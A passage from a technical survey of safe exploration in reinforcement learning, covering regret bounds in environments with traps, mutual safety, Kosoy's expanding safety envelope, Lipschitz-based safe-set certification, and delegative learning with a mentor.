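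In many classes, though, one observation can refute many hypotheses at once. Sunehag and Hutter describe such classes using laws, each of which predicts part of what the agent will see. An environment is a combination of laws that never contradict each other and together predict everything. When an observation contradicts a law, it rules out every environment that contains that law. For example, 20 fixed yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 environments, but 40 laws, one for each possible value of each feature, generate all of them. An optimistic agent meets at most 20 contradictions, because the 20 laws that make up the true environment are never refuted. If the assumption about L still holds, the regret is at most 21·L + 20 + L′, compared with a bound of over a million times L without the laws. Laws don't help in this way with the password, because each wrong attempt rules out only one candidate.

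*Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (Gopalan and Mannor, 2014) shows a similar saving when outcomes are random. In a queue where packets arrive at one unknown rate, every step gives the agent evidence about that rate, and so about states it has never visited. Gopalan and Mannor simulated a queue of up to 50 packets in which two unknown numbers determined the arrival rate at every queue length. Over long horizons, Thompson sampling had much lower regret than UCRL2, which learns about each state and action separately.

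### Why safety at the start is not enough

The regret proof assumes a bounded setback after every history the learner can create, so checking only the starting position is not enough. Suppose one of three drugs, A, B and C, cures a patient at once. The patient is unharmed by a first wrong drug but dies after a second. The reward is 1 for each healthy day and 0 for each day of illness or death.

If A is the cure, the optimal policy is to give A on the first day. Under the other two hypotheses, giving A loses a day, but the doctor can still give the right drug afterwards. The same is true of B and C, so each optimal policy is safe at the start under all three hypotheses. Each pair of hypotheses is also learnable. For example, if only A or B can be the cure, the doctor gives A and, if it fails, gives B.

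The three hypotheses together are not learnable. Once the first drug has failed, two candidates remain, and the doctor has no evidence favouring either. Whichever two drugs the doctor is prepared to try, the third is the cure in one of the three environments. A doctor willing to give a second drug therefore kills the patient with probability 1/3 on average over the three environments, and so with probability at least 1/3 in one of them. Trying the drugs in a random order gives exactly 1/3 in each. Stopping after the first failure saves the patient's life but leaves the illness, which earns no more reward than death. The regret is therefore at least T/3 in some environment, even if the doctor knows T.

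The proof for mutual safety does not work once A and B have both failed. The hypothesis that C is the cure fits the evidence and is not ruled out, but C can no longer help. The setback grows with T, and no constant L bounds it.

Checking larger groups of hypotheses may not reveal the problem either. With ten drugs and a patient who can tolerate eight wrong ones, any nine hypotheses are learnable together. But the full set of ten is not learnable, because the doctor can try at most nine drugs, so even with the best strategy the patient dies one time in ten.

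An agent can also fall into a trap by switching hypotheses partway through a plan. Suppose one hypothesis recommends opening a valve and then starting a pump, and another recommends starting a heater. Either plan is safe if followed from the start. If the first hypothesis is true, however, starting the heater with the valve open causes an explosion, which the second hypothesis does not predict. An agent that opens the valve and then switches to the second hypothesis would start the heater and cause that explosion. Gimelfarb and Kim study a version of Thompson sampling that can mix plans in this way because it draws a new hypothesis at every step. Their main condition therefore covers every policy that, in each state, takes an action that is optimal under some hypothesis. All these policies must keep returning to a state in which every hypothesis's optimal action is informative. With finitely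 many hypotheses, the expected probability that the agent assigns to false ones then falls exponentially.

### Changing hypotheses only at a safe place

The agent can avoid most of these difficulties if it changes hypotheses only where all its options are still open. In the algorithm that Gopalan and Mannor analyse, the agent draws a hypothesis at the starting state, follows that hypothesis's optimal policy until it returns there, and then draws again. They assume that every hypothesis's optimal policy is certain to return to the starting state in the true MDP. Since the designer doesn't know which MDP is true, the practical way to ensure this is to check that each policy is certain to return under every hypothesis, which makes the condition a form of mutual safety. The three-drug example fails this check because a patient who has had a wrong drug can't return to the starting state of having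 had none.

For a finite class, Gopalan and Mannor prove that, with high probability, the agent takes at most B + C·log T suboptimal actions in T steps, where B and C do not depend on T. They also assume that the true MDP has a unique optimal policy and that the hypotheses agree on which transitions are possible, so no single observation can rule out a hypothesis.

The logarithm comes from false hypotheses that are hard to rule out. The true environment keeps a substantial probability throughout, so the agent follows the truly optimal policy a good part of the time. Any hypothesis that makes wrong predictions about that policy soon loses nearly all its probability. Other false hypotheses are wrong only about other policies, so the agent gathers evidence against them only when it acts suboptimally. It practically stops drawing them once their probability has fallen to about 1/T. Each suboptimal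 episode divides that probability by a roughly constant factor on average, so this takes a number of suboptimal episodes proportional to log T.

Safety after every history is harder to guarantee when there are infinitely many states. Adler and Subramanian (2023), in *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, study queues that can grow to any length. A policy that suits a quiet system may serve customers more slowly than they arrive in a busy one. The queue then keeps growing, and the longer the agent follows the wrong policy, the longer it takes to recover. Adler and Subramanian therefore assume that for every two hypotheses, the optimal policy for one keeps the queue stable if the other is true. Stability here means that the queue empties repeatedly, and a single limit on how slowly it does so applies to every pair.

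In Adler and Subramanian's version of Thompson sampling, when the time for one hypothesis runs out, the agent continues with the same policy until the queue is empty, and only then draws a new hypothesis. The length of the queue when the time runs out can't be known in advance, so the policy has to be able to empty it from any length. Under these and some further assumptions, they prove that the regret, averaged over the prior, grows like √T up to logarithmic factors. They verify the assumptions for a queue with a fast and a slow server and for two parallel queues, so mutual safety holds in at least some models that engineers use.

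### Optimism without mutual safety

Sunehag and Hutter themselves do not assume mutual safety, and their guarantees are correspondingly weaker. They judge the agent from the history it has reached. By their Theorem 27, an optimist in a finite class of deterministic environments eventually acts optimally from wherever it stands. By Theorem 29, its value falls short of the best still attainable by more than ε on at most

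(N − 1) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

steps, where γ is the discount factor and values run from 0 to 1/(1 − γ). With 100 hypotheses, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 1% of the largest possible value, this is about 45,600 steps.

An optimistic doctor with three drugs meets this standard even if the patient dies. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge this weakness of such standards. Optimism limits only the number of mistakes the agent makes, so mutual safety is needed to limit the harm from each mistake.

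Sunehag and Hutter defend optimism in terms of bets. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent has one set of probabilities and accepts a bet if its expected value is positive. Sunehag and Hutter allow the agent several sets of probabilities and let it accept a bet if any of them gives a positive expected value. They argue that accepting a bet may be the only way to find out how it would have gone, and that the agent can use what it learns in later bets. Such an agent does not explore for its own sake. If one option returns between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, it has no interest in the first, however uncertain its value is. But it would choose an option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85 over both, which is reasonable if there are many more choices to come. The argument does not extend to traps, because a fatal bet leaves no later bets in which to use what the agent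 learned.

For environments with traps, Sunehag and Hutter suggest an agent that first rules out every action that would lead to disaster under some hypothesis, then makes the optimistic choice among the rest. When the two buttons carry unequal stakes, this agent presses A, the prudent choice. With equal stakes, it would rule out both buttons, and Sunehag and Hutter concede that it would then have to reconsider both.

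In the boiler example, a strict pessimist would stay at low pressure forever, because either alloy could produce any record of leaks. For random environments, Sunehag and Hutter drop a hypothesis once the probability it assigns to the history falls below z times the highest probability any hypothesis assigns. With N hypotheses, the chance of ever dropping the true one is at most z(N − 1). If the pessimist used this rule with z at one in a million, it would run at low pressure until one hypothesis made the history over a million times as probable as the other did, then choose the high setting that the surviving hypothesis recommends. This is the explore-then-commit policy with early stopping.

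Pessimism can increase an agent's regret when the danger is small. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests this in a two-armed bandit where one arm may be a trap. It compares ordinary Bayesian agents with one that plans for the worst case over possibilities to which it assigns no probabilities. When the Bayesian agents started out wrongly confident that the world was mostly safe, they kept pulling the trapped arm and often suffered catastrophes. Thompson sampling reduced their regret only slightly. In a world that was fairly safe, the cautious agent had substantially higher regret than the others because it kept guarding against a small risk.

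## Classes whose dangers can be detected in advance

A cautious agent gives up less if it can find out which of the dangers it fears are real. Many traps give some warning. Thin ice creaks before it breaks, and a bottle of poison usually has a label.

An action is suspect if it is a trap under some of the hypotheses that still fit the evidence and safe under others. A class has detectable dangers if the agent can always determine whether a suspect action is a trap, with an arbitrarily small probability of error, using only actions that are safe under all the remaining hypotheses. It must be able to do this with a sublinear loss of reward, and before it has to take the suspect action or give up the reward that the action could lead to.

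The boiler meets this condition because leaks at low pressure reveal which high setting is fatal. In that example, one safe policy provides evidence about everything the agent needs to know. An agent can also learn about dangers one at a time, detecting each from a place it can reach only after dealing with the previous danger.

### A label that is right 60% of the time

Suppose the panel in the two-button problem has a smudged label that names the good button. Each reading of the label takes one step, earns nothing, and is correct with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The agent takes n readings and presses the button that most of them name.

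On average, 60% of the readings are correct. The majority can mislead the agent only if this share drops to 50% or less, which is at least 0.1 below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent readings strays, limits the probability of this to

e^(−2 · n · 0.1²) = e^(−n/50)

If n is 50 ln T, rounded up, the probability is at most 1/T. As with the boiler, wrong choices then add at most 1 to the expected regret, so in both environments,

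Reg(π, μ, T) ≤ n + 1

For a million steps, the agent takes 691 readings and its regret is at most 692, about 0.07% of the reward. (The boiler's leaks provide the same evidence, and the slightly sharper explore-then-commit bound gave 677 days.) Here too, the agent has to know its horizon.

If each reading is correct with probability q, the agent needs ln T / (2(q − 1/2)²) readings. For a million steps, this gives:

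| Accuracy of a reading | Readings needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 44 |
| 60% | 691 |
| 51% | 69,078 |
| 50.1% | 6.9 million |

In the last row, the agent would need more readings than it has steps. The class is still learnable, but the bound is no use until the horizon reaches about 8 million steps.

The agent must also know whether the label is usually right or usually wrong. Suppose we add two environments in which each reading is wrong 60% of the time. If most readings are A, either A is good and the label is usually right, or B is good and the label is usually wrong. The agent can't tell these two environments apart, however many readings it takes, so the enlarged class is as unlearnable as the buttons without a label.

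Regret is also linear if the agent can gather evidence only until a deadline, as it would be if the boiler's leaks stopped after a week. Suppose the label fades completely after 100 readings. The agent's best policy is to follow the majority of the readings and toss a coin if there is a tie, which leads it to press the wrong button about 2.2% of the time. No policy has a lower error rate in both environments, so the regret in one of them is at least about 0.022T, or 22,000 over a million steps. With ten readings, the error rate is 27%.

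A gradually fading signal can cause the same problem. If the nth reading is correct with probability 1/2 + 0.1/n, even infinitely many readings leave a positive chance of error. The evidence in each reading is roughly proportional to the square of 0.1/n, and these squares have a finite sum.

### The expanding safety envelope

Kosoy proposes the "expanding safety envelope" for learning about dangers one at a time. Each hypothesis is an MDP with a list of actions marked as safe in particular states. Every marked action must be safe under that hypothesis, and in every state at least one marked action must be optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. The list need not include every safe action.

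The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the actions that are marked under every hypothesis it still considers. These are its certified actions.
2. It picks at random among the certified actions until it settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting, and it learns what the certified actions do there.
3. It discards the hypotheses that conflict with what it has learned.
4. With fewer hypotheses left, more actions may be marked under all of them. If so, it adds these and goes back to step 2.

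The process stops when step 4 adds nothing. The agent fails if by then it has too few certified actions to follow an optimal policy, or if it ever reaches a state with no certified action.

Suppose a corridor has three doors, each with two handles, one of them fatal. A plate on each door shows which handle is safe, but the agent can read it only when standing in front of that door. Beyond the last door, the agent earns 1 per step. The agent starts with eight hypotheses, one for each combination of safe handles. At the first door, reading the plate is safe under all eight, but each handle is fatal under four. Reading the plate leaves four hypotheses, and the same first handle is safe under all of them. The agent goes through and reads the second plate, which leaves two hypotheses, and the third plate leaves one. An agent that already knew the safe handles would get through in three steps,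 while the learner needs six, so its regret is 3.

The earlier corridor, with a thousand doors and ten handles on each, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of safe handles. If all of them are hypotheses, the class is not learnable without plates, but adding plates makes it learnable with a regret of 1,000.

Kosoy's scheme assumes that in step 2 the agent learns the relevant probabilities exactly. In practice it has to tolerate some error, and the errors add up. Suppose each of the thousand doors has two handles, and each reading of a plate is correct with probability 0.6. To keep the total risk below 1/T, the agent needs 50 ln(1,000T) readings at each door. With a horizon of a million steps, that is 1,037 readings per door, so the agent would run out of time before it finished reading. With a horizon of a billion, reading would take about 1.4 million steps, or 0.14% of the total.

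A computer can check in advance whether the scheme will succeed, in time polynomial in the number of states and hypotheses. Checking whether an arbitrary class is learnable is far harder. Kosoy's check is manageable because, under any one hypothesis, the sets of states in which the agent might settle don't overlap, so there are at most as many sets as states.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes comparing such an agent with the best policy that uses only discoverable safe actions, which is a weaker standard than sublinear regret. In the two-button problem without a label, waiting is the only safe action the agent can discover, so an agent that waits forever meets the standard perfectly even though it earns no reward.

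A rich prior causes a more serious difficulty. For almost any action, the class of all computable environments includes one in which everything looks normal until the agent takes that action and is destroyed. In the corridor, one such hypothesis is that the first 499 plates are right and the 500th is wrong. Nothing the agent sees before it turns the 500th handle can rule this out, so no handle is ever safe under all the hypotheses. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* accepts that with a rich prior, an agent can only approximately discover which actions are safe.

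If the agent ignores hypotheses that seem unlikely enough, small risks can add up. With a 0.1% risk at each of a thousand doors, it has only a 37% chance of getting through. Kosoy expects that guaranteeing any kind of optimality for agents that take such risks would be computationally intractable. She instead suggests a guarantee that applies if the agent's current probabilities ever come close to a simpler prior for which the envelope works. From then on, the agent should perform nearly as well as it would under that prior. One measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors assign to the same event. At a distance of 0.01, a policy that is certain to avoid traps under the simpler prior has at most a 1% chance of falling into one under the agent's current probabilities.

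Kosoy hopes to use the same approach for mistakes that are merely slow to repair. The diameter in UCRL2's regret bound reflects even detours that a sensible agent could foresee. If the agent treated foreseeable detours as traps and used the envelope to avoid them, its regret might depend only on the unforeseeable ones. She concludes that, in general, an agent should be optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty it can resolve only with large loss.

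### Knowing enough before the next danger

Some of Kosoy's other suggestions don't use lists of marked actions. In one, a sequence of learners explores the environment, each more powerful than the last, for instance with more computing power. The first learner must have a low rate of falling into traps from the start. The second must have a low rate after seeing the first one's observations, and so on. The learners can be separate agents or stages of a single agent.

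If later learners run for longer, their risk per step must also be lower. Suppose the first learner acts for 1,000 steps with a one-in-a-million risk of falling into a trap at each step, or about 0.1% in total. If the second acts for a million steps at the same risk per step, it has a 63% chance of falling into a trap. To keep its total risk at 0.1%, it needs a risk of about one in a billion per step. The first learner's observations must therefore allow the second to reduce the risk per step to a thousandth of what the first faced.

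Another possible condition is that the agent starts in a region where it can recover from its mistakes, and that fully knowing this region is enough to infer the rest of the environment, including its traps. The agent can then explore the region with a method designed for communicating MDPs and leave only when it knows what lies outside. A chemist who tests milligram samples to learn which compounds explode is in roughly this position. Kosoy remarks that the condition covers a very broad range of learnable priors and offers no way to choose among them.

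An agent can apply what it learns in one region to another only if something connects the two. Kosoy's example is analytic functions, such as polynomials, sines and exponentials, which equal a power series near every point. If two of these functions agree on any interval of the number line, however short, they agree everywhere. Computer programs in general don't have this property, because a program may behave differently once some quantity exceeds 1, and exploring only values below 1 would never reveal that.

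But the property requires exact knowledge. Suppose an analytic function gives the danger at each pressure, and the agent has measured it at every pressure from 0 to 1 with an error of up to 0.001. The agent wants to know the danger at pressure 2. Two polynomials of degree 5 can differ by at most 0.001 everywhere from 0 to 1 and still differ by 3.4 at 2. For polynomials of degree 10, the difference at 2 can exceed 22,000. If the degree has no limit, the measurements put no limit on the danger at 2. An agent with imperfect instruments therefore also needs a numerical limit on how quickly the danger can change.

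### Certifying new states from nearby ones

Roboticists have built working methods that rely on such limits and require that the agent can always get back. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call a policy safe if an agent recalled at a random time can return home with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.98. This probability reflects both chance and the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

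Setting out can be unsafe even when a way back exists under every hypothesis. In one of their examples, two possible worlds are equally likely, and the way back differs between them. The agent is certain that a way back exists but does not know which one is right, so setting out is unsafe. In another example, the same action is part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one, which differ in what the agent does afterwards. They conclude that safety is a property of whole policies and that a list of safe states or actions cannot capture it.

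Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Their agent instead follows a stricter rule that a computer can check quickly, but this sometimes makes the agent reject safe routes. The agent also needs beliefs that link different places, because otherwise it could learn about a place only by going there.

The method was tested in a simulation of a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. With an ordinary exploration method, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the entropy of its height map, a measure of its uncertainty, by 3,214. The safe method kept the rover mobile, which let it reduce the entropy by 7,680 when the required return probability was 0.98 and by 35,975 when it was 0.70.

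Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, study an agent that knows exactly where each action leads but does not know the safety value g(s) of each state s. The agent can take noisy measurements of g, and must stay in states where g(s) is at least a threshold h. It starts in a set of states that it knows to be safe. The function g is Lipschitz continuous with a known constant L, so it changes by at most L per unit of distance between states.

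Let low(s′) be a lower confidence bound on the safety value of a certified state s′. The agent can add a state s to its safe set if

low(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h

The agent must also be able to reach s from the certified states and return to them, passing only through safe states. Suppose the threshold is 0, L is 2 per metre and the agent measures a value of 5 with an error of at most 1. The lower bound is 4, so everything within 2 metres satisfies the inequality. The agent walks to the edge of this area and measures again. If the lower bound there is 3, everything within 1.5 metres of that point also satisfies the inequality.

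Turchetta and colleagues prove that the agent never visits an unsafe state, with probability at least 1 − δ for a δ the designer chooses. Within a finite number of measurements, it also certifies as safe every state that any algorithm could certify from the same start, up to a chosen accuracy. Kosoy's envelope gives the same kind of guarantee. If a strip of unsafe states separates the agent from an area with higher rewards, the agent never reaches that area, and its regret may be linear. But it can get from any state in the certified region to any other, so methods for communicating MDPs apply there.

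In a simulation on a patch of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, this method explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck early, and another that ignored the safety value tried to cross the edge of a crater.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, keep this scheme but estimate g by averaging nearby measurements, which needs much less computation. Their safety proof is a short induction. The starting states are safe by assumption. If every state certified so far is safe and the confidence bounds hold, then for any newly certified state s,

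g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ low(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h

so s is safe too.

Murali and colleagues also prove that after a finite exploration phase the agent's policy is close to the best one within the safe region. Averaging over neighbours introduces an error of up to L times the averaging radius, and their bound on the policy's loss per step is more than twice that. With the values in their experiments, the bound stays above 0.16 units of reward per step however long the agent runs. To get sublinear regret even within the safe region, the designer would have to shrink the radius as the horizon grew, which would require more measurements.

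### Random and unknown dynamics

A real rover may skid, so the same action can take it to different places. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to random transitions whose probabilities the agent knows. The agent heads for a new state only if every state it might land in on the way is safe and it can get back from each of them, whatever skids occur. For continuous spaces, where tracking all these sets of states takes too much computation, the paper drops the requirement to return. The agent then remains safe from moment to moment but may get stuck.

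If the agent doesn't know the dynamics, it needs something else to fall back on. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give it a cautious policy that is safe from the start, perhaps trained in a simulator, and a budget for the harm it may do. Before each new action, the agent adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further harm if it takes the action and then switches to the cautious policy. If the budget is 10 and the harm so far is 6, it goes ahead when the estimate is 3 and switches when the estimate is 5. (The actual rule also discounts later harm.)

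Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected harm stays within the budget in every episode, and they bound the agent's total regret over the episodes. But their agent starts afresh after each episode, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent whose mistakes have lasting consequences. It also requires known limits on how quickly the dynamics, rewards and harms can change.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single pessimistic estimate with many randomly drawn models of the dynamics and requires the policy to be safe in the sampled models. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the true dynamics. The theorem's safety guarantee requires a worst-case number of samples. Far fewer were enough in the experiments, but an agent that uses the smaller number has only experimental evidence that it is safe.

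### Where a false certificate comes from

The induction proof fails if a starting state is unsafe, if a confidence bound is wrong or if L is too small. In the numerical example, the agent certified every state within 2 metres of a state whose value was at least 4. If the value can fall by 3 per metre, a certified state 2 metres away may have a value of −2, which is below the threshold. Setting L very high avoids this but can prevent exploration. With L at 5 and states a metre apart, a lower bound of 4 certifies no neighbour, so the agent never leaves its starting point.

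Confidence bounds often fail because designers replace proven bounds with narrower ones. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examine this problem in a neighbouring field, where an algorithm must tune a machine's settings while avoiding dangerous ones. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of the most popular family of algorithms set the width of the bounds by a rule of thumb, which voids the safety guarantee. In their simulations, such rules led to significant errors even in fairly easy cases.

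The Mars simulation by Turchetta and colleagues also departed from its theorem. With 525 measurements and a 5% allowance for failure, the constant that sets the width of the theorem's bounds should be more than 200,000. The experiments used 2, because the proven bounds would have made the rover far too cautious. The rover came to no harm, but the theorem did not guarantee this. When Murali and colleagues ran an older method with a similar fixed constant on their own Mars data, it entered an unsafe state once while expanding its safe set.

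For most of these methods, the proven bounds assume a limit on the norm of the safety function, a measure of how complicated the function is. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently cannot reliably derive this limit from what they know about a machine, and in their experiments, limits that were too low led to significant safety violations. Their longer study, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), offers an algorithm whose safety does not depend on the norm. It needs only a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement noise, which engineers can sometimes get from physics or detailed simulations.

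Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, instead estimate the norm from data. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and picks an upper limit that covers nearly all of their norms. They prove that this limit probably covers the true function's norm too, provided that norm behaves like another draw from the same distribution.

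Measurements from the explored region cannot fully test such an assumption. Suppose two environments have the same gentle slope, except that one has a cliff one step beyond the last measurement. If the agent can't see from where it stands whether the cliff is there, and can get more reward only by taking that step, it faces the two-button problem with the option to wait. A known Lipschitz constant solves the problem by excluding the environment with the cliff from the class. Turchetta and colleagues say it is impossible to guarantee safety without any prior knowledge of the safety function, and give a function with sudden jumps as an example.

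## The view that outside help is needed

An agent can detect dangers in advance only if it can reach the evidence safely. When it can't, someone else may already have that evidence. This view leaves the environments unchanged and gives the agent a mentor, an outside party it can ask to choose or demonstrate an action. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make learning possible into three groups: every error is recoverable, the agent knows enough beforehand to avoid disaster, or it can get outside help. They put asymptotic optimality in the first group, because that criterion doesn't count past errors against the agent. Kosoy argues for help on practical grounds. For any task that people can do, someone already has the necessary knowledge, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, so asking a person may be easier than programming it in.

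If a mentor never enters a trap, asking the mentor at every step is a safe policy in every environment the agent might face. The agent can also learn about the environment from the mentor's choices. In the two-button problem, a mentor who knows which button is good presses it, and the agent's regret is zero.

Adding a mentor changes the class, because each hypothesis now describes both an environment and a mentor. The two hypotheses here are "A is good and the mentor presses A" and "B is good and the mentor presses B". If we add the two in which the mentor presses the bad button, the class is unlearnable again, as it was with a label that might be systematically wrong. Any theorem showing that a mentor makes learning possible therefore has to exclude some mentors.

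### Delegative reinforcement learning

In Kosoy's setting, delegative reinforcement learning, the environment is an MDP with finitely many states. At each step the agent either acts itself or delegates to the mentor. The mentor's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the next state. The agent can't ask for the mentor's opinion and then decide whether to follow it.

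Kosoy makes two assumptions about the mentor, which must hold in every state:

1. The mentor takes only safe actions.
2. With probability greater than ε, the mentor takes an action that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

Kosoy calls such a mentor ε-sane. Her previous theory, in which only the mentor saw the rewards, required the mentor to choose the optimal action more often than any other.

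A sane mentor can still perform poorly. If all ten arms are safe and only one gives any reward, a mentor who pulls arms at random is sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegates to this mentor gets a tenth of the available reward, so its regret is linear. To avoid this, the agent has to learn from the mentor and then do better than the mentor does.

An agent can learn safely from a mentor that never enters a trap, because any action the mentor might take in a state is safe there. Suppose a panel has three buttons that the agent can press repeatedly. Button C always gives a reward of 1/2. Either A gives 1 and B is fatal, or B gives 1 and A is fatal. The mentor presses C 90% of the time and the better safe button 10% of the time. If A is the good button, the agent delegates to the mentor until it sees the mentor press A, which takes ten steps on average, and then presses A itself.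 Nine of those ten steps give 1/2 instead of 1, so the agent's expected regret is 4.5 over any long horizon. The mentor acting alone would lose an average of 0.45 per step forever.

In general, evidence about the mentor and the environment is noisy, and the agent can rarely rule out a hypothesis completely. Kosoy's algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling, also known as posterior sampling, with a check before each action:

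1. At the start of each episode of m steps, the agent draws a hypothesis according to its current probabilities. The environment does not reset between episodes.
2. At each step, it finds the action that is optimal under that hypothesis. If the mentor might take this action under every remaining hypothesis, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its probabilities after each step and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.
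4. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, it takes any action that passes the check until the episode ends, and delegates when there is none.

Discarding unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take small risks. Without this step, a single far-fetched hypothesis could keep it delegating forever.

### What the regret bound depends on

With N hypotheses and A actions, the agent's regret, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most a constant times

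ηN + κ/m + √((1 − γ) · m · ln N / η) + ((1 − γ) · m · ln N / η²) · (1/ε + A)

Here κ measures how much loss a survivable mistake can cause, averaged over the hypotheses. The first term covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, the second covers the loss from changing plans every m steps, the third covers the loss from following false hypotheses, and the fourth covers the loss from delegating.

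Kosoy bounds the number of delegations by measuring how much the agent learns from them. The agent delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so it expects to gain information at least on the order of ηε each time. It has only ln N to learn in total, so it expects to delegate at most about ln N/(ηε) times.

A lower threshold η makes the agent less likely to discard the truth but more likely to delegate. Kosoy balances the terms by letting η shrink like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and m grow like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). In every environment of the class, the regret is then at most a constant times

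(N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (κ + 1))^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

This goes to zero as γ approaches 1, and corresponds to a regret of order T^(3/4) over T steps. With high probability, the number of delegations grows only like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), which corresponds to T^(1/4).

The bound is useful only for long horizons. If we ignore the constant and take ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and κ = 10, the bound drops below 1 only when the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), exceeds about 300 million steps.

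Plaut and colleagues describe the bound in Kosoy's theorem as linear in the number of states, but it has no such term. Kosoy leaves a bound in terms of states to future work. The number of states matters indirectly, through κ and N. If the agent knows only that the MDP is deterministic, with ten states and two actions, there are 10²⁰ possible MDPs, and the factor N^(3/2) in the bound is 10³⁰. The theorem is therefore most useful when the designer can narrow the possible MDPs to a short list.

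In a comment on Kosoy's 2017 post, Michael Cohen suggested that the result covers only ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. He pointed to a step in the proof that drops states the agent can't reach from the start, but this step doesn't remove the traps. In the two-button problem, the agent can reach both the good and bad states from the start, though it can't get from one to the other.

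### A sane mentor is not always enough

Kosoy also gives a counterexample showing that the theorem does not extend to arbitrary environments. An agent can take actions a and b for no reward until it commits by taking action c. If it commits at step n, it can earn rewards only between steps n and 2n. The frequency of these rewards equals the share of a among the agent's earlier actions in one of the two environments, and the share of b in the other. With a discount factor γ close to 1, the best plan is to take only the action that counts towards rewards for about 0.69/(1 − γ) steps and then commit, which has a value of 1/4.

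Suppose the mentor knows when to commit, but tosses a coin to choose between a and b until then. One wrong choice loses about one step's reward, which is negligible in the long run, and the mentor makes the best choice at least half the time. This mentor therefore meets the intent of both conditions. But the coin tosses look the same in both environments, and neither environment reveals anything before the agent commits. The agent could learn which action was right only after it can no longer use the information.

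If the agent has favoured one action, the mentor's choice of when to commit may give it a hint. But a mentor who times this optimally never commits before about step 0.69/(1 − γ). By then, in at least one of the two environments, the agent has taken the wrong action so many times that its regret would stay above 0.07 even if it then learned the truth, however close γ was to 1.

In a finite MDP, safe actions never lower the expected long-run reward still available, no matter how many the agent takes. But in the counterexample, many individually harmless actions add up to a permanent loss. Kosoy considers a stricter condition on the mentor, which would also rule out small losses in the distant future, but suspects it might be too demanding.

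### Carrying advice over to similar situations

A real agent may never see exactly the same state twice, so it can't wait for the mentor to demonstrate an action in every state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. They represent each situation x as a point in n-dimensional space. Let μ(x, y) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe in the current round if the agent takes action y, and let M(x) be the mentor's action in situation x. Their assumption, local generalization, is that for some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

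|μ(x, M(x)) − μ(x, M(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should also work for a similar spot of 3.1 mm. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the designer needs a representation that puts the two cases far apart. The agent doesn't have to know L, but it must measure how far a new situation is from those it has already asked about.

In the 2024 paper, the agent's goal is only to survive all T rounds with nearly the same probability as the mentor. Local generalization is not enough for this, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its probability of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case.

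The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections and chooses the right action in each one independently. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and slightly risky in the middle, so local generalization holds. Suppose L = 1, and the agent faces a million random situations spread over 10,000 sections but asks for help only 1,000 times. It gets no advice in at least 90% of the sections, and it picks the wrong action in about half of these. The average risk per wrong action is only 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes so many wrong actions that its chance of surviving is less than 1 in 50,000.

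The agent therefore needs to know something about how the mentor behaves. In the positive theorem, it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and this class must be simple enough to learn when there are no catastrophes. It is sufficient for the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. It is also sufficient for the class to have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations its policies can label in every possible way, if there is also a limit on how sharply situations can concentrate in a small region. Under either condition, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help go to zero as T grows.

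### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may get very little reward. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also achieve sublinear regret in MDPs with traps while asking for help only a sublinear number of times. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can, even with infinitely many states. They assume local generalization for the MDP's transitions, meaning that replacing the mentor's action in state s with the mentor's action in s′ changes the probability of any set of next states by at most a constant L times the distance between s and s′.

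The proof has three steps, each of which reduces one learning problem to an easier one.

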